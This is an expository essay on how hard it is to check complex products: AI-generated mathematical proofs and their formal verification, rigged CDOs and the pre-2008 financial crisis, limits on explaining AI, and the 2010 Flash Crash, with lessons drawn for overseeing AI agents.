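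Two months before the proof appeared, 25 Fields Medal winners warned about this kind of result in a declaration published in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They accepted that AI can solve major open problems, but argued that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal, conceptual understanding. The proxy used to work because people could rarely solve a famous problem without having a new idea, which other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying until it could go into a textbook. An AI system can deliver the solution before any person has had the idea, so a solved problem is no longer good evidence that anyone understands more.

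Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding has always changed. Some human proofs already exceed what any one mathematician can absorb, and he thinks groups of mathematicians can interpret AI's proofs as they have interpreted each other's. That seems right for one important proof but less convincing for large numbers of them, because interpretation takes trained people's time, and OpenAI's October release alone contained 722 papers.

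How much people need to understand a result depends on what they want to do with it. *The Industrialization of Research* (Jeannot, 2026) compares AI-generated theories to the moves of a chess engine, which players trust because the engine wins. It argues that scientists can do more with theories they understand, such as debate them, extend them and tell when they will break down. A proved theorem does not break down, so mathematicians can safely rely on it without understanding why it is true. A company's purchasing system has no such guarantee, because prices, suppliers and the AI agents running it change.

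### Opacity that people created

The first section cited an argument that research-level mathematics has no bounded check, so a verifier must be nearly as competent as the author. AI is now changing that by translating ordinary arguments into a form computers can check. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, says that any mathematician with a subscription to a frontier model can now verify their own papers this way. AI also makes reading ordinary prose faster. Torres describes a 940-page, human-written draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis in which readers using AI reported problems within hours.

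The largest translation so far is of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, in more than 500 articles totalling roughly 15,000 pages. The proof was opaque because it was so long and scattered, though nobody was hiding anything. In 1983 mathematicians announced that it was complete, but a gap remained until a further 1,221 pages filled it in 2004, according to *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网.

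Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents that rewrote the proof in Lean in 24 days, producing 43.1 million lines. The work exposed many errors in the published articles, mostly misprints, mistakes in tables and missing conditions. Axiom also counted 34 departures from the published record that were more substantial. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification. 虎嗅网 reports that a 1986 argument for this theorem relied on a claim that has a counterexample. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues used a different argument in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, which involved proving a new result. Cook (2026) writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true even though the proof was wrong.

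Here AI improved people's understanding of a human product as well as their certainty about it. The flaw had remained for forty years in a proof that many specialists had worked on, and group theorists now know exactly where it was and how to get around it.

People still need to check the definitions. Xena reports that about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions determine what Axiom's theorem means. Buzzard had not met anyone who had carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptions that fit into no family. For now, he writes, the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This reasoning is sensible, because a statement that omitted a group or defined one wrongly would probably be false and so have no proof. But it is odd to rely on that inference for a proof with 43.1 million checked lines when a few experts could read the definitions.

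### Products that a seller can rig

Alpöge and Axiom wanted other people to check their work, but a seller may prefer that buyers can't check a product. Arora and colleagues imagine a contract that contains a thousand-digit number and pays out only if next January's unemployment rate, rounded to a whole number, is the last digit of one of the number's factors. A seller who made the number by multiplying its factors can estimate what the contract is worth, but even the most sophisticated bank could not. Nobody would buy such a contract, but Arora and colleagues' main claim is that a seller can hide a similar secret in bundles of ordinary loans.

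The usual bundle is a collateralised debt obligation, or CDO, which pools many loans and divides the income among investors. The shorter magazine version of *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* gives an example with 100 mortgages. Each pays $1 million, or nothing if the borrower defaults, and has a 10% chance of default. An investor with a "senior" claim receives the first $80 million, so loses money only if more than 20 borrowers default. If defaults are independent, the chance of that is less than one in a thousand. The investor does not need to know much about any single mortgage, which is why economists expected pooling to protect buyers from better-informed sellers.

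That protection can fail when a seller offers many pools and decides which loan goes into which. Suppose a bank has 1,000 classes of loans, each with 100 loans to similar borrowers. It creates 1,000 products, each containing 100 loans from different classes. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that a good loan defaults half the time, as in Arora and colleagues' model. Each product pays a fixed sum if at most 65 of its loans default and nothing otherwise. If all the loans are good, about one product in a thousand pays nothing.

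The bank secretly knows that 30 of the classes are "lemons", whose loans always default, which makes 3,000 bad loans. If it distributes the bad loans at random, each product gets about three, and two or three of the 1,000 products fail. If it packs 30 bad loans into each of 100 products, those products fail 45% of the time, and about 46 products fail in all. The buyers' losses are almost twenty times as large in the second case, even though the loans are the same.

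Buyers can see which classes each product draws on, but they do not know which classes are lemons. A brute-force check for rigging would have to consider every possible set of 30 classes, about 10^57 in all. In an example this small, buyers could instead look for pairs of classes that appear together unusually often, because two classes normally share about ten products, whereas any two lemon classes share 100. A bank with a larger portfolio can defeat this check by using many more lemon classes, so that no two of them appear together suspiciously often. It also needs a smaller proportion of bad loans in each rigged product, because random variation matters less in a large pool. A few hundred bad loans can be enough in a pool of 10,000.

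### The conjecture behind the rigged products

The buyers' problem can be stated precisely using a diagram with a dot for every class and every product, and a line between a class and a product if the product contains a loan from that class. In an honest portfolio the pattern of lines is random, while a rigged one contains a group of classes and products with too many lines between them, which computer scientists call a planted dense subgraph. Arora and colleagues assume that, for certain sizes of portfolio and hidden group, no efficient algorithm can tell the two patterns apart. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem.

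Nobody has proved this assumption. It is more specialised than the conjecture that P ≠ NP, which says roughly that some problems with easily checked solutions cannot be solved efficiently. But the assumption was consistent with the best algorithms known at the time, and cryptographers had proposed a similar one as a basis for encryption.

If the conjecture holds, no efficient method exists for solving the buyers' problem, and better AI would not change that, because an AI system is also a program running on a computer. AI might still find a faster method for portfolios of moderate size. There is also a real possibility that AI will disprove the conjecture, now that it solves major open problems in mathematics.

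Finding the rigged products is hard only because buyers do not know which classes are lemons. With a list of the lemons, they could count the bad loans in each product and identify the rigged ones at once. An AI system that accurately predicted defaults from borrowers' records would supply much of that list. The bank's advantage therefore depends on keeping loan data private as well as on the mathematics.

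Suspicion also hurts honest sellers, because buyers who cannot rule out rigging have to assume it. Arora and colleagues calculate what this might cost a seller with an average number of lemons, as a share of what the portfolio would be worth without any:

| How the seller offers the loans | Loss to the seller |
|---|---|
| One pooled product | about 1% |
| Many products, which buyers can fully check | about 2.3% |
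| The loans themselves, without pooling | about 6.2% |
| Many products, which buyers cannot fully check | about 8.5% |
| No sale at all | 9% |

The figures depend on values they chose for illustration, but they show why an honest seller would want products that buyers can check.

### Whether real products work this way

The all-or-nothing payout makes rigging unusually profitable. In an ordinary CDO, extra defaults reduce the payout gradually, and Arora and colleagues find that rigging then costs buyers much less. By their formulas, with 100 loans in each class, buyers lose about 10% of what the same lemons would cost them without pooling, compared with 1% if the pools are honest (ignoring constant factors). Even with rigging, they are better off than if they had bought the loans directly. Rigging can again cause large losses when sellers build new CDOs out of old ones. In the all-or-nothing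 version of these repackaged products, an honest portfolio loses almost nothing to lemons, but a rigged one can lose a large part of its value.

There is no evidence that any bank has planted such a pattern. Rating agencies used simple simulations that did not test for one, so a bank that wanted to pass off bad loans did not need one. Arora and colleagues accept that faulty models probably explain the mispricing before the 2008 crisis, but they argue that correct models would not have been enough. The theory is also hard to test, because trades were not public and because, in some versions of the model, buyers cannot prove that a portfolio was rigged even after losing money.

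Simpler designs avoid much of the problem. With a single pool, the seller can't choose where to put the lemons. Buyers could also insist that someone else assign the loans to pools at random. Arora and colleagues propose changing the payout formula so that a seller would need far more bad loans to affect it, which would make the pattern dense enough for known algorithms to find. They left the details to a later paper and claimed success only for their simplified model. But if a design this simple would work, a regulator might do more good by restricting how sellers build products than by buying more computing power to inspect them.

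### A limit on complete explanations

Buyers of loans at least know the formula that determines what they receive. An overseer of AI agents may want an explanation of how the agents behave, and such explanations also have a mathematical limit. Suzuki and Wang (2026) prove in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* that four things cannot all be true at once: the environment is complex, the AI performs well, the explanation of the AI is completely faithful, and people can interpret that explanation.

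Their result is an inequality that, leaving out small terms, says:

prediction error + length of the explanation ≥ complexity of the correct output

Prediction error here is the logarithm of perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts the correct output. Complexity is the length of the shortest program that could produce that output from the input (its Kolmogorov complexity). The terms on the left and right are averages over the cases the AI faces. Intuitively, a complete explanation of a good model, plus a short list of corrections, would be enough to reconstruct the correct output, so together they cannot be shorter than the output's shortest description.

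Suppose the correct output takes 10,000 bits to describe and the model's errors account for 2,000. A completely faithful explanation then needs at least 8,000 bits, or about 1,000 characters of plain text, which anyone could read. If both numbers were a thousand times larger, the explanation would be at least as long as a long novel. The limit therefore matters little for simple outputs. An agent that only approves or rejects an invoice outputs a single bit, so the limit does not rule out a short and faithful explanation. It matters more when the output is a long document or a plan with thousands of interdependent steps.

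The definition of faithfulness requires an explanation to let a program calculate, as precisely as anyone likes, the probability of every output the AI might give to every input. Few overseers need that much. For example, an auditor who wants to know whether an agent can ever exceed its budget needs to establish only that one fact about its behaviour. Suzuki and Wang recommend explaining only the parts that matter for a given use, and designing governance on the assumption that explanations will always be incomplete. But someone has to decide in advance which parts matter, and may leave out the one that causes the next failure.

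They treat length as an obstacle because people can read and remember only so much. That is true of someone working unaided, but a person with AI tools to search a long explanation might find the few relevant pages without reading the rest, as mathematicians can look up one step in Axiom's 43.1 million lines. The theorem rules out a short, complete account of a complex system, but it leaves open how well people could use a long one.

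### Four features that make checking cheap

The first factor is whether there is a written standard to check against. The Riemann hypothesis had a short one that experts had already vetted. Xena reports that merely stating the Hodge conjecture takes more than 10,000 lines of Lean on top of Mathlib, so mistakes can enter before anyone begins a proof. In purchasing, an agreed price is a written standard, but an AI checking whether a purchase was "the right system" would have to decide for itself what that means.

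The second factor is whether the records are complete. Lean's exported proof contains every step, and Rubinstein published his scripts and a dated log so that others could repeat his checks. The buyers of rigged products could see every transaction but not the quality of the loans. Without that information, checking for rigging required an intractable search instead of a simple count.

A complex product is also easier to check if the checker can examine its parts separately. The Riemann proof depends on about 1.5 million definitions and results, which a computer can check one at a time while taking the earlier ones as given. A proof twice as long takes roughly twice the work to check, and many computers can share that work. This approach doesn't work for the rigged portfolio, because each product may look normal and the evidence lies in how the products overlap.

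Finally, checking takes less work when nobody gains from obscurity. Mathematicians checked Alpöge's code using an exported copy that could not execute any malicious instructions hidden in the original. This was enough because the author had to supply a proof, and a false theorem would have had no valid proof to export. A seller of loans cannot offer the same assurance, since computer scientists believe there is no simple way to prove that a portfolio contains no hidden pattern. An overseer who can demand a proof from the producer does not have to worry much about the producer's motives. Without such a proof, the overseer has to limit what the producer can hide, for example by requiring suppliers' agents to use standard contracts whose price depends only on what is in the document.

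## How financial products outran supervisors before 2008

In the years before 2008, banks turned millions of American home loans into products that buyers, rating agencies and supervisors (the public bodies that oversee banks and markets) could not evaluate properly. When house prices fell, these products lost much of their value, and the losses helped cause a worldwide financial crisis. People designed and sold them with ordinary software and no AI.

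### From a mortgage to a product made of other products

Securitisation begins when a lender sells its mortgages instead of waiting decades for repayment. A bank sets up a company whose only purpose is to buy several thousand mortgages, and the company raises the money by selling mortgage-backed securities to investors. The borrowers' monthly payments then go to those investors.

The bank divides the securities into tranches, whose investors lose money in a set order. *The Lemon-Squeezing Problem* (Hardie and MacKenzie, 2014), which draws on 104 interviews with people in these markets, describes a typical structure. The safest 81% of the securities had the top rating, AAA. A tranche making up 3% was rated BBB, with only 1% below it to absorb losses. The BBB investors lost nothing if the mortgages lost 1% of their value, but lost everything if the mortgages lost 4%. The AAA investors were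 safe until losses reached 19%.

BBB tranches were hard to sell, so banks set up CDOs, the bundles that Arora and colleagues studied, to buy them. These CDOs pooled BBB tranches from many mortgage-backed securities instead of the loans themselves, and divided the income into tranches again. About 76% of a typical CDO was rated AAA, although its assets were mostly BBB securities. According to *The CDO Machine*, a chapter in the 2011 report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official US inquiry, banks and rating agencies justified these ratings by pointing to diversification. They believed that if one BBB security failed, another was very unlikely to fail at the same time.

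That reasoning breaks down if all the mortgage pools do badly together. Suppose every pool loses 2.2%. Each BBB tranche loses 40% of its value, and so does a CDO made of them. Investors in the safest tranche of a typical CDO were protected only against losses of up to 38% of the CDO's value, so they would lose money too. The AAA tranche of an ordinary mortgage-backed security could withstand pool losses almost nine times as large, yet both tranches had the same rating.

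Banks then repeated the process with the riskier tranches of CDOs, creating what they called a CDO-squared. Some went on to create a CDO-cubed.

### Where knowledge was lost

Before CDOs, specialist investors bought the BBB tranches. They earned a good return for the risk and insisted on enough time to examine electronic records of the individual mortgages. Investors in the safer tranches relied on their work. CDOs were themselves hard to analyse, and their managers drove the specialists out of the market by offering higher prices and asking for less time. One CDO manager, Wing Chau, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he had relied on the rating agencies.

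Kathryn Judge's *Fragmentation Nodes* (2012) examines the points at which a financial structure divides the income from an asset among many investors. Each division puts more distance between investors and borrowers, so information is lost. It also makes the arrangement harder to change, because investors with conflicting interests would have to agree.

In *Rethinking the financial network* (2009), Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, estimated how much a diligent investor would have to read. A mortgage-backed security came with about 200 pages of documents. A CDO of 150 such securities required 30,300 pages, including its own prospectus, and a CDO-squared required more than a billion.

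That last figure is wrong because its formula multiplies the pages of one document by the pages of another. The CDO-squared in the example contained 125 CDOs, so its investor had to read 125 sets of 30,300 pages and one further prospectus of 300 pages, or 3,787,800 pages in total. Someone reading a page a minute for eight hours a day would need almost 22 years, not the more than 6,000 years that the published figure implies.

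Even 3.8 million pages is a maximum, because it assumes that no two CDOs contained the same securities. Haldane's figures also allow for up to 93.75 million mortgages behind a single CDO-squared, far more than existed in the United States. Many products must have shared the same loans, which would have reduced the number of pages to read but made the products more likely to fail together.

Even investors who read everything would not have known what they owned. Many CDOs had a manager who could replace some of the securities later, and some CDOs kept buying securities for up to six months after investors had paid. CDOs that investors bought in 2005 later acquired mortgages from 2006 and 2007, when lending standards were much worse. Some CDOs also bought tranches of each other, so an analyst could not value one without first valuing the other.

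Steven Schwarcz argues in *Regulating Complexity in Financial Markets* (2009) that disclosure, the usual legal remedy for investors' ignorance, may fail when financial products are very complex. Even if the seller discloses everything, investors may reasonably decide that studying it isn't worth the effort.

### The cost of analysis and the money to pay for it

Hardie and MacKenzie compared that cost with the return on three actual products. They assumed that an investor borrowed $100 million to buy the highest-yielding AAA tranche of each, and divided the yearly return by the number of mortgages underneath:

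| Product | Yearly return | Underlying mortgages | Return per mortgage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage-backed security | $240,000 | 4,507 | $53.25 |
| CDO | $400,000 | about 352,000 | $1.14 |
| CDO-squared | $1,300,000 | about 19.6 million | $0.07 |

The most complex product returned about five times as much as the simplest but involved more than four thousand times as many mortgages. Hardie and MacKenzie compare repackaging to squeezing more and more juice from the same lemon, because it could not increase what the borrowers paid.

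The comparison exaggerates the difficulty somewhat. Loans made in the same state in the same year have much in common, so an investor doesn't need to study every mortgage separately, and several investors could share the cost of one analysis. But the interviews showed that the computing was also too slow.

Bankers and investors used a program called Intex, which turned a security's legal terms into a model of its payments. A user entered assumptions about defaults and interest rates, and Intex calculated what each tranche would receive. For an ordinary mortgage-backed security, one calculation took less than ten seconds on a bank's own servers. A rough price required about 100,000 calculations with different assumptions. One machine would take up to twelve days to run them, while a thousand machines would take less than 20 minutes if they could divide the work perfectly.

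A single calculation for a CDO took hours because the program first had to model every underlying security. At five hours each, 100,000 calculations would have taken a thousand machines three weeks. CDO managers often had a day or less to decide whether to buy a tranche, and banks revalued their trading positions daily, so analysts tried only a handful of scenarios. One told Hardie and MacKenzie that he avoided CDOs made of other CDOs because he considered them computationally intractable. He meant that the calculations took too long, a more ordinary obstacle than the pattern deliberately hidden by a seller that Arora and colleagues described.

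### Software that built the market

Intex helped investors understand mortgage-backed securities and helped banks sell them. A bank could send a buyer a file containing a security's whole structure, and the buyer could test it or ask for changes. One interviewee said the market could not have existed without Intex. As investors became comfortable with one layer, banks added another, until Intex could no longer analyze the securities adequately in the time available.

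Hardie and MacKenzie expect this kind of innovation to outpace affordable computing power unless regulators restrain it. Dan Awrey gives one reason in *Complexity, Innovation, and the Regulation of Modern Financial Markets* (2012). Rivals soon copy simple financial products and drive down the profit on them, so firms have an incentive to keep inventing more complicated ones. If he is right, a better analytical tool improves comprehension only until sellers respond. The history of CDOs fits this account, but one market is too little evidence for a general law.

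Investors also used the software less than they could have. One bank paid $1.5 million a year for Intex, and many buyers, particularly in Europe, did not subscribe. Moody's, one of the largest rating agencies, reportedly did not either.

### What the rating agencies and supervisors could see

Rating agencies assessed CDOs by treating each tranche as if it were a corporate bond with the same rating, without examining the underlying mortgages. They therefore had to assume how strongly the tranches' performance was correlated, and used a figure of around 0.3, which many people in the market thought was too low. When a small group at one agency did examine the mortgages, it found correlations of around 0.8.

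Correlation between the securities in a CDO greatly affects the risk to its safest investors. Suppose a large CDO holds securities that each have a 5% chance of defaulting and paying nothing. In the standard model, the chance that losses exceed 38% and reach the safest tranche is about 0.6% with a correlation of 0.3, and about 4.6% with a correlation of 0.8. The higher correlation makes that tranche about eight times as likely to lose money, although no single security in the pool is riskier.

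More computing did not correct this error. Standard & Poor's, another large agency, used a program that ran 500,000 scenarios in under a minute, but none of them modeled the mortgages themselves. In 2006 Moody's rated more than two new CDOs every working day. Moody's and Standard & Poor's each rated more than 10,000 mortgage-backed securities in 2006 and 2007, according to the US Senate's investigation, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. They later cut the vast majority of their AAA ratings on mortgage products to junk. On one day in January 2008, Standard & Poor's downgraded or issued warnings on more than 6,300 mortgage-backed securities and 1,900 CDOs.

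Supervisors lacked a view of the whole system. They examined institutions one at a time and knew little about the separate companies that banks had set up to hold risky assets. They also had poor data on who owed what to whom. Haldane compared this to studying an electricity grid with data on the power stations but not on the lines between them. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that a month before the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York was still asking what exposures Lehman's derivatives created.

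After Lehman failed, investors feared losses on credit default swaps, contracts that insure against a borrower's default. They believed Lehman was party to about $5 trillion of these contracts. Many of the obligations cancelled out, so net payouts on Lehman's contracts came to only about $5 billion. But nobody could establish that quickly enough to stop banks from hoarding cash and refusing to lend to one another.

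### Was complexity really the cause?

Supervisors might have failed for reasons that had little to do with complexity, such as sharing the market's optimism. In the summer of 2007, Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and US Treasury secretary Henry Paulson said publicly that the trouble in risky mortgages would be contained. Bankers seem to have believed in their products too. Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS kept large amounts of the supposedly safest CDO tranches, which they would hardly have done if they had known the true risk, and suffered some of the greatest losses.

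Poor incentives also contributed. Banks, CDO managers and rating agencies earned fees on the volume of securities sold. National Mortgage Professional's *Goldman, Ratings Agencies and Others Blasted in Senate Report for "Crappy" MBS* describes internal emails in which rating agency staff acknowledged that their ratings would not hold. The Senate investigation also found that officials at the Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw savings banks, neglected their duties in order to protect a bank they regarded as their "constituent".

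The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that supervisors had ample power in many areas and chose not to use it, although deregulation had left gaps, notably in derivatives. The Federal Reserve could have set standards for mortgage lending, and the Securities and Exchange Commission could have required investment banks to hold more capital. But the inquiry also found that policymakers did not clearly understand the system they oversaw, and thought risk had been spread out when it had become concentrated. Only six of the inquiry's ten members endorsed its report, and all six were Democrats, according to Insurance Journal (2011).

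The behaviour of short sellers, who profit when prices fall, helps to separate these explanations. They had a strong financial reason to study the products and could take as long as they liked. Several correctly predicted that mortgage-backed securities would collapse. Yet most of them bet against those securities and not against CDOs, even though betting against CDOs would have made them more money. Hardie and MacKenzie suggest that CDOs may have been too difficult even for them. If so, better incentives would have been enough for people to understand the simpler mortgage-backed securities but perhaps not the layered CDOs.

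Citigroup provides more direct evidence. In late 2007, US regulators told the bank to calculate how much capital it needed against its AAA CDOs as soon as possible. By then it had every reason to find the answer, and far more money and data than an ordinary investor, but the calculation still took several months.

Complexity therefore seems to have made CDOs hard to value, but supervisors could have prevented much of the damage without valuing them. The underlying loans were fairly simple, and there were widespread reports of predatory lending. A rule that borrowers must be able to afford their mortgages would have made every product built on those mortgages safer. Similarly, the rating agency's staff had calculated a much better correlation figure in an experiment, but they had no responsibility for CDO ratings, and the agency went on using the old one.

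### Rules that grew with the products

Supervisors also responded to complexity with more detailed rules, more reporting and more staff. Haldane and Madouros (2012) criticised this approach in *The dog and the frisbee*. The title comes from the observation that a dog can catch a frisbee without knowing any physics, by running so that its angle of gaze to the frisbee stays roughly constant.

Their main example was the Basel accords, the international rules on how much capital banks must have. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders suffer. The 1988 accord was 30 pages long and sorted assets into five risk categories, so a bank could calculate its requirement with pen and paper. The 2004 version had 347 pages and encouraged banks to use their own risk models. The revisions after the crisis brought the total to 616 pages. By then a large bank might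 have to estimate several million parameters, often from only a few years or decades of data.

In 1980 the UK had one financial supervisor for roughly every 11,000 people who worked in finance, and by 2011 it had one for every 300. The figures come from different agencies before and after 1997, so part of the rise may reflect wider responsibilities. A British bank's regulatory return grew from about 150 entries in 1974 to more than 7,500.

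Judging by the staffing figures, the number of supervisors per finance worker grew by about 12% a year. Credit default swaps outstanding grew more than 64-fold between 2000 and 2007, or about 81% a year. If supervisory capacity and load had grown at these two rates, supervisors who began with twice the capacity they needed would have been overloaded within a year and a half. This illustration is rough, because the volume of swaps is a poor measure of the work needed to supervise them, but it shows that a new market can grow much faster than supervisory staff even when staffing increases substantially.

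### A test of simple and complex measures

Haldane and Madouros tested whether the complex capital rules had at least been better at identifying weak banks. They compared the leverage ratio, which divides a bank's capital by all its assets, with the Basel ratio, which divides it by assets weighted by their estimated risk. If a bank has $4 of capital and $100 of assets that count as only $40 under the rules because they are rated fairly safe, its leverage ratio is 4% but its Basel ratio is 10%, which makes the bank look much healthier.

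One study examined about 100 banks that each had more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006. Of these, 37 later failed or needed government intervention. Those 37 had entered the crisis with leverage ratios that were on average 1.2 percentage points lower than the survivors'. That difference was statistically significant, but the difference in risk-based ratios was not. In a smaller group of 45 banks, the simplest measure, the market value of a bank's shares relative to its assets, explained about ten times as much of the variation in outcomes as the Basel ratio.

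The result reversed for smaller banks. Among about 8,500 US banks, of which 442 failed, the risk-based ratio predicted failure and the leverage ratio did not. Haldane and Madouros suggested that risk models may work better for simple banks. Alternatively, they suggested, some banks may have met the existing US minimum leverage ratio while buying riskier assets, which only the risk-based ratio would reveal.

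They also predicted failures among the smaller banks with a model that used five standard indicators: capital, asset quality, management, earnings and liquidity. They fitted it to random samples of banks and tested it on about 4,300 others, repeating this 10,000 times for each sample size. With samples of 100 banks, the model did worse than any one of its indicators alone, and even worse than assuming that every bank was equally likely to fail. With 1,000 banks it beat that assumption, but liquidity alone still predicted better. When a complex model is fitted to little data, it picks up chance patterns that don't hold for other banks.

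This evidence does not fully support the speech's sweeping conclusion that complexity should be met with simplicity. The large-bank test covers one crisis and only 37 failures, some of them government rescues that may have reflected political choices as well as weakness. Haldane and Madouros also knew which banks had failed when they chose what to compare. Defenders of risk weights further object, as the speech acknowledges, that once a simple ratio becomes the main rule, banks have a reason to favor the riskiest assets it allows. The small-bank result is consistent with that objection. A sensible compromise is to make banks satisfy both a simple limit and a detailed one, and Haldane and Madouros recommended giving the two more equal weight.

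### What the reforms achieved

A simple rule can be too lenient. The post-crisis Basel rules introduced an international minimum leverage ratio of 3%, but Haldane and Madouros estimated that the largest banks would have needed more than 7% to guard against failure in the crisis, and that about 4% would have best balanced missed failures against false alarms.

Other reforms added to the rulebook. The Glass-Steagall Act, the main US response to the banking failures of the 1930s, had 37 pages. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 had 848 and called for almost 400 further sets of rules. By July 2012, regulators had finished a third of those, which filled another 8,843 pages. Hardie and MacKenzie think that higher capital requirements and limits on borrowing help, but largely by accident, because no reform was designed around the limit on how much analysis a product's returns can pay for.

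Some reforms simplified the system itself. A central counterparty stands between the two sides of every trade, so each firm needs to worry only about the central counterparty, not a long chain of strangers. Haldane reported a simulation of how uncertainty about those chains would affect the price of default insurance. When the seller had 50 counterparties, each with a 30% chance of failing, the range of plausible prices was 1.36 percentage points wide. With one central counterparty, the range fell to zero, but this benefit depends on the central counterparty never failing.

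Haldane had also called for a map of the claims between financial institutions. In 2009 the G20 governments agreed that firms should report their privately negotiated derivatives to trade repositories, which are central databases open to the authorities. Collecting the data proved easier than using it. In March 2013 Scott O'Malia, a commissioner at the US derivatives regulator, said in a speech that its staff could not find the trades of the "London Whale" in the files, although this JPMorgan trader's enormous positions had lost billions of dollars the year before and were already famous. The regulator had told firms what to report but had not specified a format, and the files crashed its software.

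The repositories therefore made trades less secret but did not immediately help supervisors understand them. AI could now help with this problem, since language models are good at converting records between formats. But they cannot recover information that a firm left out or reveal a trade that nobody reported.

### What carries over to AI-run operations

The most important difference between 2008 and today is that supervisors then had no tools comparable to AI. Their software could add up the numbers that banks submitted, but it could not read a prospectus and explain it. If an AI model can read a page for a tenth of a cent, reading all 3.8 million pages behind Haldane's CDO-squared would cost about $3,800, less than 1% of the $1.3 million a year that an investor could earn from such a product. The crisis therefore does not show that supervisors with AI would fall behind in the same way.

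AI would have been less help in estimating how likely mortgages were to default together. The United States had seen no recent nationwide fall in house prices, so the records contained little evidence of how one would affect borrowers. Nobody could stage a housing crash to find out, but overseers of AI agents can partly avoid this problem by running experiments. For example, a firm can copy its purchasing agents into a simulation and halve their budgets. It would learn less about how suppliers and other firms' agents would react.

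The limit on what a firm can afford to check also applies to AI-run operations. If a firm makes two cents on a machine-to-machine transaction, it cannot spend five cents checking it. Cheaper AI makes each check cheaper, but it also makes it worthwhile to do more and smaller deals. Firms may therefore respond to better tools by building something more complicated, as the banks did in response to Intex.

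Before 2008, many investors trusted the same ratings, and banks used similar risk models, so they made the same mistakes at the same time. Overseers who all rely on a few AI models could also make shared mistakes. They could lose their independent experts too, as the mortgage market lost the specialists who used to read the loan records.

The comparison with 2008 is weaker on the scale of the harm. Major investment banks had borrowed so heavily that a small fall in asset values could wipe them out, and their failure threatened everyone who had lent to them. A company's AI purchasing agents might be just as hard to understand as a CDO, but if they spend only the company's own money, their mistakes would hurt mainly its owners. Mistakes in buying office supplies also tend to be noticed within weeks, while a bad mortgage can take years to default. The comparison is closer where AI agents trade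 with borrowed money, or where many firms depend on the same agents.

Supervisors already face a new case of financial complexity, again created largely by people. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, describes the financing of AI investment as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that stress in one area is increasingly likely to spread to others. Financing is circular when, for example, a supplier invests in a customer that uses the money to buy the supplier's products. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank's estimate that the largest technology firms will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8% of all bonds from companies with sound credit ratings. Supervisors can now use AI to read the contracts behind these deals if the companies hand them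 over.

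## Reconstructing market crashes that unfolded in minutes

During the Flash Crash, on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged for about four and a half minutes, then regained almost all of the loss in the next fifteen. Nearly $1 trillion of market value was lost and recovered, as Better Markets (2026), a campaign group, recalls, and no news could explain it. The crash was over before anyone could study it, whereas the mortgage products had outpaced supervisors over several years. But electronic exchanges had recorded the crash in great detail, so investigators had much better data than the supervisors of CDOs. The investigators still took almost five months to publish an explanation, and parts of it remain in dispute.

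### The Flash Crash minute by minute

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Investors trade it to bet on the whole stock market or to protect themselves against a fall. Staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), wrote the official report. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, quote its timeline, and Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, add details. In New York time, the main events were:

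- 2:32: A mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shares against a fall. Prices were already volatile and buyers were becoming scarce. The company's program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts that the market had traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.
- 2:41: Prices began to plunge.
- 2:45:28: The program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Waiting buyers wanted fewer than 1,050, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The exchange's software paused E-mini trading for five seconds.
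- 2:45:33: Trading resumed, and the E-mini soon began to recover.
- 2:49: Shares in Accenture, a consulting firm, sold for one cent. They had cost $39.98 three minutes earlier and cost $39.51 a minute later.
- 3:08: The E-mini was nearly back to its level before the plunge.

Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices that differed by at least 60% from those at 2:40. Many of these trades came from ordinary savers' orders.

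The official report blamed the way the selling program interacted with faster ones. Suppose the market trades 10,000 contracts in one minute, so the program sells 900 in the next. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade constantly and hold very little for long, buy the 900 and quickly resell them to one another. If this doubles the volume, the program starts selling 1,800 a minute, even though no additional investor wants to own any. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders and other short-term dealers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could trade contracts among themselves but could not absorb an order for 75,000.

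### An explanation that kept changing

The regulators' staff published preliminary findings twelve days after the crash. According to Compliance Week, the 151-page document set out six main hypotheses and findings and reported no evidence of a typing error, hacking or terrorism. The final report came out on 30 September, 147 days after the crash. It did not name the company behind the large sale, which CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) said was widely reported to be Waddell & Reed. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the E-mini trades, objected that such an order was too small or too common to explain such an extreme event.

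Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, who had the best data, then changed their emphasis. In a 2011 draft, they concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse. In the version published in 2017, they avoided claims about cause and stressed that these traders behaved as they had on the previous three days. The traders could have behaved as usual and still made the crash worse, because they tended to buy as prices rose and sell as prices fell, which may do little harm on a calm day and a lot when everyone else has stopped buying.

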